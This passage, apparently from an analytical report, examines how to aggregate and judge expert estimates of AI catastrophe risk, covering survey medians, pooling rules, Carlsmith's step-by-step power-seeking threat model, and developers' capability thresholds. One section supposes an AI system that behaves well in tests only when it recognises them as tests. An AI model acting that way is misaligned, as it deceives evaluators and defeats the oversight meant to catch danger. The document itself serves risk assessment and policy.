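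The wording of the question also matters. In 2023 the median was 5% for the general question but 10% for disasters caused by an inability to control AI, even though the general question includes those disasters. It would be inconsistent for one person to give both answers, but different people answered the two versions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective.

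When researchers describe their concerns in their own words, they seldom put extinction first. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes mostly more immediate and more social concerns, and Portfolio cites a survey of over 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main worry. These findings are consistent with the probability estimates, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still spend more time worrying about fake videos.

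The definition of catastrophe can also be much broader. In late 2025, 272 experts took part in a Delphi study, in which people revise their answers over several rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that they judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years under business as usual. But the study's examples of catastrophe included a financial loss above $100 billion, so these figures cannot be compared with estimates of extinction.

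### Forecasters and experts who could not agree

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) debated the risks and tried to change each other's minds. Afterwards, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. These estimates cover a narrower outcome than the AI Impacts surveys, which also include permanent disempowerment and set no date in their general question.

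The tournament's researchers also gave one group of respondents examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". This group's extinction probabilities were nearly a million times lower than those given under the usual wording. AI Impacts considers this result extreme and knows of only one such finding. It also points out that someone who meant 0.0001% would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%. This is a fair reply, but the experiment suggests that many people have no stable opinion about very small probabilities.

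FRI then brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk, to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other. Participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds, but they expected the answer to one of the best to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

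A split like this does not show in an average. If half of a panel answers 20% and the other half 0.12%, the mean is about 10%, which nobody on the panel believes. The median could be any value between the two answers, and adding one more sceptic would lower it to 0.12%.

Experts on FRI's newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel show similar disagreement about a much better-defined event, whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a set of famous problems in mathematics) by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the panel's 2025 forecasts, in which a quarter of the experts gave a probability of 81% and another quarter gave 30% (presumably the upper and lower quartiles). The outcome will show which experts were closer, which is not true of a forecast of extinction.

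### Five answers and three averages

Suppose five experts put the risk at 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10% and 50%. The median is 2% and the arithmetic mean is 12.5%. Many forecasters prefer a third average, the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. The method multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability:

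- pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)
- pooled probability = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds)

For the five experts the pooled odds are 0.0258, which gives 2.5%. The table shows what happens when one of them changes her answer.

| Change | Median | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Highest answer rises from 50% to 99% | 2% | 22.3% | 6.1% |
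| Lowest answer falls from 0.1% to 1 in a million | 2% | 12.5% | 0.6% |
| Lowest answer falls to zero | 2% | 12.5% | 0% |

The arithmetic mean is sensitive to high answers, and the geometric mean of odds is sensitive to very low ones. A single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean zero, however many other experts respond. An analyst therefore has to replace zeros with some small number, and the result depends on the number she picks. This is a serious drawback for a survey in which people may write 0% when they mean "very unlikely".

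A few careless or extreme answers hardly change the mean of a large survey, although avoiding their influence is the usual argument for the median. One joke answer among 1,489 can move the mean by at most 0.07 percentage points. If 5% of respondents wrote 50% without thinking, they would add 2.5 points, which is noticeable but still much less than the gap between the mean and the median.

Jaime Sevilla, a researcher and author of several forum posts on combining forecasts, recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default. One of his reasons is that it gives the same result whether the analyst pools the experts' estimates before or after they update on new evidence. Suppose the experts learn something that is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. By Bayes' theorem, each should multiply her odds by four. The geometric mean of odds then gives 9.4% either way, while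 the arithmetic mean gives 36% if the analyst pools before the update and 24% if she pools after it.

The inconsistency disappears if the analyst also updates her trust in the experts. The pessimists gave the evidence a higher probability than the optimists did, so she should now give the pessimists more weight. If she weights each expert by the probability they gave the evidence, the arithmetic mean after the update is also 36%. The argument therefore supports the geometric mean only if new evidence gives no reason to trust one expert over another.

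Sevilla's other reason for using the geometric mean of odds is that it produced better forecasts than the arithmetic mean or the median in two large comparisons he cites, though in one of them the geometric mean of the probabilities themselves did better still. He also tentatively recommends extremising, or pushing the pooled forecast further from even odds, on the theory that each forecaster knows something the others do not. Raising the pooled odds in the example to the power 1.5 lowers the estimate from 2.5% to 0.4%. Extremising makes sense if the five forecasters have separate reasons for thinking a disaster unlikely, but much less sense if they are reacting differently to the same few arguments.

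*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean. In one of its examples, one expert gives 1%, another gives 10%, and the reader doesn't know which to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If the reader thinks exactly one expert is right, and is equally likely to be either one, her probability has to be 5.5%.

The arithmetic mean also has the advantage that when an analyst divides a risk into parts, the pooled parts add up to the pooled total. Suppose one expert gives 1% to extinction and 19% to permanent disempowerment, and another gives 19% to extinction and 1% to disempowerment, so both put the total at 20%. The geometric mean of odds gives 4.6% for each part, which adds up to only 9.3%. The arithmetic mean gives 10% for each, which adds up to 20%. A regulator who pooled the experts' estimates cause by cause with the geometric mean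 could therefore get a total lower than any expert's own.

Which average is better depends on why the experts disagree. If they share roughly the same understanding and differ because of noise or because each has some private information, the geometric mean of odds is a reasonable choice. If they hold incompatible theories of how AI will develop, the reader's probability should be the arithmetic mean, which Sevilla also recommends for combining models with mutually exclusive assumptions. Disagreement about AI catastrophe seems to come mostly from incompatible theories, since FRI's two groups discussed the same evidence at length and still differed by a factor of more than 150.

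### Carlsmith's six steps

An assessor can also estimate the risk by combining the probabilities of separate steps. In a 2021 report on power-seeking AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Advanced AI systems that plan and act strategically become possible and affordable to build | 65% |
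| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look worth deploying | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause very great damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity as a whole has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | 5% |

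Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The report gives one number for each step, although nobody knows any of them precisely. An analyst could instead put an epistemic distribution on each one to see how the result changes.

A simpler chain of four steps, each with a mean probability of 40%, makes the effect easier to see. If all four probabilities are known exactly, the risk is 0.4⁴, or 2.56%. Suppose instead that each probability is uncertain and equally likely to be low or high, independently of the others.

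| Possible values for each step | Mean risk | Median risk | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.56% | 2.56% | 2.56% |
| 25% or 55% | 2.56% | 1.9% | 9.2% |
| 10% or 70% | 2.56% | 0.49% | 24% |
| 1% or 79% | 2.56% | 0.006% | 39% |

The mean stays the same because, for independent quantities, the average of a product is the product of the averages. The median falls because one low step is enough to make the whole product small, whereas a large product needs every step to be high. In the third row there is only a 1 in 16 chance that all four steps are at 70%, but that case supplies 59% of the mean. (A lopsided spread can have the opposite effect on the median. If a step is probably a little above 40% but has a small chance of being near zero, the median can rise.)

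### Froolow's "dissolved" risk

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates's entry in a 2022 contest on AI forecasts (also posted online under the name Froolow), applied this kind of calculation to Carlsmith's argument. Bates collected different people's estimates for each of Carlsmith's steps, drew one at random for every step, multiplied them, and repeated this many times. The resulting "best estimate" of the risk of a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI was 1.6%, well below the 7% to 35% that the contest had treated as its error bars. Bates thought the true risk was more likely than not below 3%, and argued that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude.

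The model for the essay was a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people see no sign of other civilisations when standard estimates suggest there should be many. Those estimates multiply the number of stars by a series of fractions, such as the share of planets on which life begins. In a toy version, 100 billion stars and nine fractions of 0.1 each give an expected 100 civilisations in the galaxy, and the chance of finding none is about 1 in 10^43. If each fraction could be anything from 0 to 0.2, the expected number is still 100, but the chance of an empty galaxy rises to more than one in five. An empty galaxy is then no longer surprising, which largely resolves the paradox.

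This reasoning works for civilisations because the puzzle concerns the chance that there are none. "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" correctly averages that chance over the possible values of the fractions, and the average is high because many combinations leave the galaxy almost empty. For AI, the corresponding quantity is the chance of a catastrophe. Averaging it over the possible values of Carlsmith's steps gives the mean risk, which doesn't fall as the steps become more uncertain. If the estimates Bates collected had averaged the same as Carlsmith's, independent draws would have left the mean at 5%.

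So Bates's finding that the risk is probably below 3% can be true while the probability of catastrophe is well above 3%. The essay shows that much of the danger may lie in a minority of possible worlds. Research into which kind of world this is would therefore be very valuable, just as inspecting the suspect plant would be. But the essay doesn't show that experts who put the risk higher are wrong.

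The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds over the simulated worlds. In the comments on *Dissolving AI Risk*, the forum version of the essay, one reader asked whether such odds have any meaning that justifies using them as a probability. The four-step chain suggests that they do not. With steps of 10% or 70%, the geometric mean of odds is 0.5%, which implies 50 catastrophes in 10,000 worlds. But about 256 of 10,000 worlds drawn from that distribution would have a catastrophe, and anyone who sold insurance at the lower figure would soon go bankrupt. Another commenter defended the geometric mean as a default for combining the forecasts of equally good forecasters, while noting that Ord, a co-author of the Fermi paper, had argued against it. That defence applies to opinions about a single risk, whereas Bates had turned the opinions into possible worlds, only one of which can be real.

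Drawing each step's probability independently can also understate the mean risk. Someone who thinks AI will be hard to control may also think that its failures will be hard to contain, but independent draws can combine an optimist's answer to one question with a pessimist's answer to the next. In the four-step chain, suppose the steps are either all 10% or all 70%, with equal credence. The mean risk is then 12%, almost five times as high as with independent steps. Reactor analysts know this effect from identical pumps and call it the state-of-knowledge correlation. Whether it is as strong in Carlsmith's argument depends on how much one underlying question, such as how hard it is to align AI with human intentions, determines the probabilities of several steps.

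Critics also objected that the essay treats the numbers in Carlsmith's chain as uncertain but not the chain itself. A chain in which every step is necessary leaves out other routes to the same outcome. If an analyst gives 90% credence to a model with a risk of 1.6% and 10% to another with a risk of 20%, the mean is 3.4%, and more than half of that comes from the second model. Bates accepted that the structure was uncertain but doubted that this must raise the estimate, since the contest's specific scenario might be less likely under other models, such as those in which deliberate misuse of AI comes first. In a follow-up essay, Bates changed the structure so that a catastrophe and a solution to the alignment problem could arrive in either order, which reduced the estimate by about a third.

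## One AI risk estimate judged by each rule

Suppose an assessor has to estimate the probability that deploying a new AI system will cause a catastrophe. She represents her uncertainty about this probability with a lognormal distribution that has a median of 0.01% and a 95th percentile of 1%. A real example would be hard to find because, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), AI developers' criteria for acceptable risk are most often limits on what a model can do rather than on the probability of harm.

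The error factor is 100, so σ is 2.80. With values above 1 counted as certainty, the mean has two parts:

- Values below 1 contribute median × exp(σ²/2) × Φ((ln(1/median) − σ²)/σ). This is 0.01% × 50.4 × Φ(0.49), or 0.35%.
- Values above 1 make up 0.05% of the distribution and contribute 0.05%.

The mean is therefore about 0.40%, or 40 times the median, and lies at about the 91st percentile. The top 5% of the distribution accounts for 84% of the mean, and the top 1% alone accounts for 60%.

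For minimax regret, the assessor uses the range from her 5th percentile (0.0001%) to her 95th, which has a midpoint of 0.50%. The comparison below assumes that the regulator has set the safety goal at the break-even risk.

| Safety goal | Chance that the true risk is above the goal | Median (0.01%) | Mean (0.40%) | Minimax regret (0.50%) | 95th percentile (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 60% | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
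| 0.1% | 21% | Accept | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 0.45% | 9% | Accept | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| 0.7% | 6% | Accept | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| 2% | 3% | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |

The rules give different results for any goal between 0.01% and 1%. With a goal of 0.1%, judging by the median suggests a tenfold safety margin, but the mean is four times the goal.

With an error factor of 3 and the same median, the mean would be 0.0125%, the midpoint 0.017% and the 95th percentile 0.03%. All four rules would then reject the system at a goal of 0.005% and accept it at the other four goals. The rules would give different results only for goals between 0.01% and 0.03%.

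A developer could therefore avoid most of the argument about which rule to use by narrowing the distribution, but testing alone cannot narrow it this far. By the zero-failure formula, a developer would need about 10,000 deployments without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.03%, and nobody could responsibly run that experiment.

### How the worst 1% changes the mean

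The top 1% of the distribution starts at a risk of 6.7% and has an average risk of 24%. In these cases the assessor is badly wrong about the system, for example because the system behaved well in tests only when it could recognise them as tests. Only the risk in these cases changes in the table.

| Risk in the top 1% of the distribution | Mean | Result with a goal of 0.45% |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7% throughout (the 99th percentile) | 0.23% | Accept |
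| 24% on average (the original distribution) | 0.40% | Accept |
| 50% throughout | 0.66% | Reject |
| 100% throughout | 1.16% | Reject |

The median, the midpoint and the 95th percentile each stay the same from row to row. In the last row, the mean is higher than the 95th percentile.

With a goal of 0.45%, the mean becomes unacceptable when the average risk in the top 1% reaches 29%. To defend her result, the assessor would have to distinguish an average of 24% from one of 29% in cases she considers only 1% likely, which nobody can do.

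The mean can still give a clear answer for other goals. The lower 99% of the distribution contributes 0.16% to the mean, so the system fails a goal of 0.1% even if the risk in the top 1% is zero. If catastrophe is certain in the top 1%, the mean is 1.16%, which still meets a goal of 2%. An auditor can calculate these two bounds without settling any dispute about the extreme tail. The dispute matters only if the goal lies between them, and the auditor then needs to examine the judgement behind the tail estimate.

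### What a developer gains by shaping the estimate

Suppose the goal is 0.3%. The original mean of 0.40% exceeds it, but the developer's analyst can argue that the extreme tail of a lognormal distribution comes from a convenient formula, not from evidence about AI. Setting the top 1% to 6.7% lowers the mean to 0.23%. A critic can reply that if the system is dangerous at all, catastrophe is about as likely as not, and this assumption raises the mean to 0.66%. Both assumptions are defensible, and an auditor who sees only the final mean cannot tell which one the analyst made. The auditor should ask how much of the mean comes from the top 1% and which scenarios account for it.

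A real safeguard that limited the risk in the worst cases to 6.7% would also lower the mean to 0.23%. A regulator who uses the mean therefore gives a developer as much credit for an unsupported assumption about the tail as for building the safeguard. A regulator who uses the 95th percentile gives no credit for either. Her rule is harder to manipulate in this way, but a developer who only needs to satisfy it has no reason to pay for the safeguard.

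The 95th percentile creates a different temptation for the developer, because it can drop sharply when the credence in a dangerous scenario falls below 5%. Arguing that credence down from 6% to 4% may let the system pass, whereas the mean would still include two-thirds of the scenario's original contribution.

A developer can also sway minimax regret by adding an option, as the ten-plant proposal showed. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) describes this dependence on irrelevant alternatives as very widespread when decision-makers use regret.

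A regulator can have someone other than the developer estimate the risk, but this does not remove the pressure for a low estimate. *How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, would give outside assessors the same access to AI companies as employees have. The government would compare a weighted average of their estimates with a ceiling, such as a 1% existential risk per company per month. This is a mean rule, at least for combining different assessors' estimates. AI Futures Project warns that companies will press the assessors to find their systems safe, and that it is difficult to build an institution that can withstand this.

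Suppose five equally weighted assessors put the monthly risk at 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 1% and 4%. The mean is 1.18%, above the ceiling. If the company persuades the most worried assessor to say 3% instead of 4%, the mean falls to 0.98% and the company complies. Persuading the least worried assessor to say zero would lower the mean by only 0.02 points. A company judged by the mean will therefore concentrate on the most worried assessor, arguing with her or trying to have her replaced.

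Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Dark Speculation* that one team write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes and that insurance underwriters independently estimate how likely and how costly each one is. They base this on US terrorism insurance, where the government has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb containing radioactive caesium at a named street corner in Atlanta. The process is meant to reveal dangers that nobody has considered and to restrain pessimism about scenarios that prove implausible when spelled out.

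For the hypothetical deployment, this division would make it harder for one interested party to choose both the worst cases and their probabilities. The probabilities could still be inaccurate, because the underwriters would have no record of AI catastrophes to work from. The mean would also still omit any scenario that nobody had written.

### Which rule suits a single irreversible catastrophe

The median is appealing because arguments about the extreme tail cannot change it. Bates argued in print for paying more attention to the bulk of the distribution. But a median below the goal shows only that the risk is more likely than not to be acceptable. That could be good enough if mistakes in either direction were about equally harmful, or if the developer could correct them. Neither is true here, because wrongly approving the product would be permanent, while wrongly rejecting it would delay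 something useful.

The mean has the strongest theoretical case because the decision concerns one event and the mean is the assessor's probability of it. It can also help her decide whether to wait. Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm and deployment would bring 4.5 units of benefit, so the break-even risk is 0.45%. Deploying now has an expected payoff of about 0.5. Suppose also that a year of research would reliably reveal whether the true risk is in the top 5% of her distribution. If it were not, the mean risk would fall to 0.07%, and she could deploy. Ignoring losses from the delay, waiting for the research has an expected payoff of 3.7, so it would be worthwhile even if the delay removed 70% of the benefit. An assessor who used the median would expect a payoff of 4.4 from deploying at once and would see no reason to wait.

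Such reliable research may not exist, and the size of the benefit is also uncertain. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates the risk at which a planner who maximises expected utility would be indifferent between having transformative AI and not having it. This break-even risk rises with faster economic growth and falls with greater risk aversion. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, the planner very often accepts no risk.

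*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) raises a similar difficulty in safety engineering, where analysts usually combine a hazard's probability with its severity. If a deployment has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity appears to be infinite. A regulator who accepted that conclusion would reject the hypothetical system, and every other system with a risk above zero, whichever estimate she used. The choice between mean and median therefore matters only if the regulator is willing to accept some risk.

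An upper percentile is useful when the regulator wants a margin for error that grows with the uncertainty. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, recommend thresholds with margins of safety for uncertain estimates. The 95th percentile is 3 times the median for the narrow distribution and 100 times the median for the wide one. A regulator could instead add a fixed margin to the mean, for example by setting the goal at a tenth of the risk she would accept. This would also account for the worst cases, but it wouldn't resolve the dispute about the top 1%.

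For AI catastrophe, less seems to have been written in favour of the 95th percentile than of averages or worst-case rules. A practical objection is that the necessary confidence is hard to justify. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examined a small part of a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. That part had seven elements, and 95% confidence in all of them together required 99.3% confidence in each (0.993⁷ is about 0.95). With 95% confidence in each, the combined confidence would be only about 70%. Confidence in a complete argument about a new AI system could easily be very low, so a strict percentile rule might prevent every deployment.

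Worst-case and minimax-regret rules suit an assessor who does not trust her own probability distribution. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) criticise researchers who adopt a prior with little credible basis. But the range in the hypothetical example comes from the distribution that such an assessor rejects. Unless she has a better source for the upper end of the range, minimax regret still relies on that distribution.

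In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026), Dominitz and Manski try to make the division between possible and impossible scenarios less sharp. The decision-maker gives each scenario a number from 0 to 1 for how fully it belongs on the list of possibilities, then multiplies the regret in that scenario by its number. The numbers do not have to add up to 1.

In the example, with a break-even risk of 0.7% and a loss of 100 units, the greatest regret is 0.3 from deploying and 0.7 from refusing, so the decision-maker deploys. If someone adds a scenario with a 50% risk, deploying has a regret of 49.3 in that scenario, which is multiplied by the scenario's membership. She still deploys if the membership is 0.01, which gives 0.49, but refuses if it is 0.02, which gives 0.99. Dominitz and Manski leave the choice of membership to the decision-maker, so people who disagree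 about how seriously to take the worst cases can still disagree about what membership to give them.

A worst-case guarantee can also be expensive. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a regulator who promises to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling and to delay AI development by at most a year. She has to keep both promises for every level of safety-research productivity that she cannot rule out. The numbers in the main scenario come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, since nobody has measured this productivity:

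- Without protection, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the risk about 5.8 times.
- Each halving takes 2.9 months if a company devotes all its computing power to safety, which makes about 17 months in total.
- Development may take at most 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy can keep both promises.

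Under one policy that keeps them down to 69% of the assumed productivity, customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and all of the value over the first two. At that productivity, the policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% if development goes ahead at full speed. If the regulator could rule out anything below the assumed productivity, the five-year loss would fall to about 4%.

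In Gan's model, waiting also carries risk. If safety research achieves nothing, a pause only prolongs exposure to the models already in use. Refusing the hypothetical deployment is therefore not necessarily the safe choice, and the risk of refusing has to be estimated too.

A regulator can also use the mean for the technology and a worst-case rule for the developer. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a firm that may gain more from success, or suffer less from failure, than society does, and that may know things the regulator does not. The technology cannot be scaled back, so going slowly preserves the option of stopping if bad news arrives, but it delays the benefits. The regulator uses her own information to find the pace with the highest expected payoff for society, caps the firm at that pace, and adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. In their model, this gives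 the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm knows or wants.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), which analyses a related rule, acknowledges some tension in averaging over one kind of uncertainty while assuming the worst about another. Combining the two seems reasonable for AI, because an assessor often has better grounds for distrusting a developer with a stake in the decision than for assuming the worst about the technology. But the cap depends on the regulator's own expected payoff, and in the hypothetical example that payoff still depends heavily on the top 1% of her distribution.

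## What AI developers and regulators compare with a risk threshold

Most AI developers test what a model can do and compare the results with capability thresholds, rather than comparing a probability of catastrophe with a limit. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company has decided that it needs more safeguards. One might be the ability to guide someone through acquiring a biological weapon. Companies publish their thresholds in safety frameworks, most of which followed an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to define when a severe risk would be intolerable.

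### Severity without probability

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. No company met the criterion of stating the most risk it will accept as a combination of probability and severity. The highest score on that criterion was 10%, which Meta, OpenAI and the start-up Magic received for partial steps.

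Some companies define the harm. xAI's framework refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from an attack. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A safety goal also needs a maximum acceptable probability, and these definitions don't include one. A company using them might accept a 1 in 10 chance of such a disaster or only 1 in a million, so there is no limit to compare a mean or median estimate with.

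Most of the capability thresholds are vague too. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for putting numbers on them, and a typical threshold is "meaningful uplift", with no amount specified. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself, several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace, is more precise. No company set a measurable target for its safeguards, such as a success rate below 1% for attempts to get round them.

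The scores cover written commitments, so they may not reflect risk estimates that a company makes internally and doesn't publish. They also describe the 2025 versions of the frameworks, which companies revise. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, from April 2026, still describes reliance on capability thresholds as the best practice among leading developers.

### "Cannot rule out" as an upper bound

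In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a then-unreleased model, had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability. It placed the model at that level in September. A "cannot rule out" designation looks like an upper-percentile rule because it applies unless the evidence excludes the capability. A median rule would apply only if the model probably had the capability.

One important similarity is that uncertainty counts against the developer. Suppose a model is dangerous if it succeeds in more than 15% of realistic attacks, and it fails in each of 20 independent trials. By the zero-failure formula from reliability testing, its success rate is at most 14% with 95% confidence. After only five failed trials, the limit would be 45%, and the developer could not rule out that the model is dangerous.

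But the phrase doesn't specify a confidence level. At 99% confidence, the limit after 20 trials is 21%, so the same evidence rules out the capability at the lower confidence level but not at 99%. An evaluator who wants to avoid a designation could choose the lower level without anyone outside the company knowing.

The designation also puts a bound on capability rather than risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung observe in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that companies seem to consider mostly whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that harm is. They warn that this can make thresholds too strict, because attackers may lack access to the model or society may have better defences.

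It can also make them too lenient. Suppose a company has 30% credence that model A has a dangerous capability, which would carry a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, and 1% credence that model B has a different capability, which would carry a 20% risk. If the company treats a capability as ruled out at 1% credence, it designates A and clears B, even though the mean risk is 0.03% for A and 0.2% for B.

A cautious designation makes most sense as a trigger for safeguards, because a false alarm then does much less harm than a missed danger. Designers of advanced reactors use 95th percentiles in a similar way, but they also have a numerical goal for the plant's total mean risk. AI developers have no such goal for the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. A company that combines an upper bound on capability with an optimistic estimate of its safeguards does not get an upper bound on the risk.

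### How a risk limit can set a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues want risk limits to inform decisions about AI but not determine them, because risk estimates are still so poor. For now, they see the limits as useful mainly for setting capability thresholds. A company or regulator would decide how much risk is tolerable, model how a capability could lead to harm, and find the level of capability at which the estimated risk exceeds the limit.

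Whoever sets the capability threshold then has to choose between the mean, median and percentile when setting it. In this invented example, the limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster per year, and each estimate has an error factor of 10. All risks are expressed as chances per 1,000 per year.

| What the model can do | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain published methods | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
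| Correct a user's mistakes | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3 |
| Plan the whole project | 0.9 | 2.4 | 9 |
| Do most of the work alone | 3 | 8 | 30 |

A company that uses the 95th percentile needs safeguards once a model can correct mistakes. One that uses the mean can wait until a model can plan the project, and one that uses the median can wait until a model does most of the work. Once the company has set this threshold, testers check only what a model can do, and the framework lists abilities without the risk estimate used to choose them.

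Koessler and colleagues mention expected deaths as a possible unit for risk limits. Using this unit would amount to comparing the mean estimate with the limit, provided the analyst averages over her uncertainty about the probability as well as over chance. They argue that a common unit would let a company spend its safety budget consistently across risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. To do this, the company would also have to use the same statistic for both. If it used medians, it would spend too little on whichever risk it understood less well.

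They also expect a limit set in advance to stop companies from deciding afterwards that whatever risk they found was acceptable. They acknowledge that such a limit also strengthens the incentive to produce low estimates.

### Mean uplift or the upper end of its interval

In the Berkeley recommendations of February 2025, Raman and colleagues suggest that developers measure uplift, the improvement in people's performance when they have help from an AI model. Depending on the study's design, the developer could check that either the mean uplift or the upper end of its confidence interval is below the threshold. If the interval includes the threshold, they recommend a larger study.

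Suppose 40 volunteers attempt a laboratory task with a model's help and 40 without it. Twenty succeed with help and 14 without, so the mean uplift is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −6 to 36 points. If the threshold is 20 points, the model passes when the developer compares the mean with it but fails when the developer uses the upper end of the interval. The developer would need about 730 volunteers in each group to bring the upper end below 20 points at the same success rates.

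The two tests give very different protection when the study is small. If the true uplift is 25 points and the study has 40 people in each group, the measured uplift has about a one in three chance of being below 20, which would let the model pass on the mean. The chance of passing on the upper end is below 1%. The upper end seems the better choice for a threshold that matters, since it gives the developer a reason to pay for a larger study to reduce the error, and the mean does not.

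However, the interval covers only sampling error, as do EPA's confidence limits on a chemical's potency. It does not include uncertainty about whether the volunteers resemble real attackers, whether the task resembles making a real weapon, or how often anyone would try to make one.

Raman and colleagues allow for some of this with margins of safety. They suggest acting when an increase in risk is "substantial", before it becomes "severe". For models that anyone can download and modify, they suggest a threshold about halfway to a human expert's ability. They would also set some thresholds without counting any protection from safeguards, because users can often get round them. These margins are sensible but rest on judgement, and "halfway" isn't tied to a particular level of confidence.

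Other guidance compares a point estimate with a threshold. In an example from *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), an organisation with a risk threshold of 0.25 considers a new system acceptable because its estimated score is 0.18. The paper recommends confidence bounds elsewhere, but the example has none. If the upper bound on the score were 0.27, the organisation would have to decide whether to compare that bound or the estimate with the threshold.

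### Expected damage in SaferAI's cyber models

SaferAI, the research organisation behind the 2025 evaluation of frameworks, has developed a way to estimate risk itself. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

- Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method. For cyberattacks there are about 560 combinations, so the analysts keep a small representative set.
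- Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.
- Estimate these factors without AI, from past incidents and expert advice.
- Choose tests that indicate how much an AI system could help.
- Ask experts how each factor would change if an AI system could solve test problems up to a given difficulty. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and her confidence that the truth lies between them.
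- Fit a distribution to each answer and combine the distributions by simulation.

The fitted distributions are often lopsided. For a quantity such as the number of attempts, the curve has a lower limit a, a most likely value m and an upper limit b, and its mean is (a + 4m + b)/6. If an expert's most likely value is 10 attempts a year and the fitted limits are 2 and 60, the mean is 17.

Each run of the simulation picks one expert at random and draws every factor from that expert's distributions, which preserves any general optimism or pessimism in the expert's answers. The overall mean is therefore the arithmetic mean of the experts' means, so one pessimistic expert can raise it considerably.

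*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack and estimates the expected (mean) annual damage in dollars for each. Its charts show how many times higher this mean is with AI than without it, along with the 25th and 75th percentiles.

Nine human experts assessed one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. In their estimates of the risk with AI, the mean is above the 75th percentile. If the distribution were lognormal, its error factor would be at least 9 and its mean at least 2.5 times its median.

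An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose the median estimates are 200 gangs, 50 attempts per gang each year, a 2% chance of success per attempt and $200,000 of damage per success. The factors are independent and lognormal, with error factors of 3, 3, 2 and 5 respectively. AI then doubles the median number of attempts and makes the damage harder to predict, raising its error factor from 5 to 10. The table gives the expected damage in millions of dollars per year.

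| Estimate | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 15 | 25 | 1.6 times |
| Median | 40 | 80 | 2.0 times |
| 75th percentile | 104 | 259 | 2.5 times |
| Mean | 110 | 364 | 3.3 times |
| 95th percentile | 416 | 1,400 | 3.4 times |

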